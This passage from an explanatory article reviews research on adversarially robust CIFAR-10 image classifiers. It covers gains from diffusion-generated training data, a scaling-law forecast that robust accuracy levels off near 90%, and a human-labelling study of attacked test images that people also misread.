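| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | More photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two networks from 2020 have the same architecture, and training with extra photographs raised robust accuracy by almost nine points. In later years, training with generated images matched and then exceeded the results with photographs, though the training methods also changed. The 2024 network still led the list in May 2026, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), an October tutorial on networks with certified robustness, calls that network's result the state of the art.

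Wang and colleagues' method uses no photographs beyond the original 50,000, even to train the diffusion model. The generated images are therefore new samples from a model of those photographs and add no new observations. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on generated images alone, and it reached 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% robust accuracy. This suggests that the original dataset contains much more information about robust classification than min-max training extracts from it directly.

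*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses the diffusion model in another way, adding a term to the loss that makes a classifier's internal activations on attacked images resemble those of a diffusion model. Without any generated images, this raised a WRN-34-10's clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% and its robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. With 50 million generated images and a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the method reached 95.13% clean and 72.03% robust accuracy. That clean accuracy is slightly above the ordinary network's in the table, so robustness on CIFAR-10 no longer requires a large loss of clean accuracy.

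Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the most important reason generated data helps, although earlier work attributed the gains mainly to it. They point to evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. Training on generated images also concentrated the information a network uses for classification into fewer directions.

Adding 4 million generated images to adversarial training on ImageNet raised the robust accuracy of two pretrained networks from 49.40% to 54.34% and from 51.62% to 54.88% at a budget of 4/255. But the second network's accuracy against changes of Euclidean norm 2, which it was not trained to resist, fell from 53.26% to 50.75%.

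Generated images help certified networks too. *LipNeXt* (2026) found that larger networks had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy, and attributed this to the small dataset. Adding generated images improved the results. According to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, such images have raised certified accuracy by up to 8 points, but this approach is unlikely to scale indefinitely.

### Diminishing returns

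Robust accuracy rises slowly at this scale in the comparisons by Huang and colleagues. A WRN-28-10 trained with a million generated images had 63.35% robust accuracy, and training it for twice as long raised this to 63.96%. With 20 million images and three times as much training again, it reached 67.31%. Twenty times as many images is about 4.3 doublings, so each doubling added less than one point on average, even with the longer training. Prach and Lampert found a gain of 5 points per doubling, but they used a different measure of robustness and much smaller sets of real images.

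Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to results like these. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million images from generators of varying quality. For a network with N parameters and D training images, they predict the loss as

A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images, so the formula can estimate the loss with unlimited perfect images.

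The formula showed that the previous record holder was too large for its training data. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the record holder, which had 267 million parameters. Training the network that set the 73.71% record took 500 million samples, including 300 million different generated images, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

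Even with perfect generated images, the predicted robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people also score about 90% on the attacked images, and that a network would need about 10³⁰ operations to match them. That is roughly a billion times the compute used to set the record, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 fast AI chips from 2024.

An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and this one is based on a single dataset, one family of networks and one training method. A more efficient method could change the curve, so Bartoldson and colleagues recommend work on algorithms and architectures rather than scaling alone. But the estimate suggests that more images of the same kind are unlikely to solve the problem under current methods.

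### Images that people also misread

To find out why the predicted accuracy stops at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also classify images, labelled them. On average, the three people gave about 64% of these images their original label. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher on the same images before the attack.

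If people classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The attacks targeted the network, so this figure doesn't measure human robustness. An attack designed to mislead people might reduce their accuracy further.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class. The rest no longer showed any clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

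Three labellers from one team are a small sample, and the number of invalid images depends on the cutoff. Still, the study shows that the standard budget of 8/255, which excludes small rotations, is too broad for some CIFAR-10 images. A network would have to disagree with people about those images to get a perfect score on the benchmark. Earlier studies found that attacks on robust networks mislead people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so invalid images may make up a growing share of the remaining errors as networks improve.

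Preliminary results from the same team suggest that attacks during training can also produce invalid images, a problem Sharif and colleagues had warned about.
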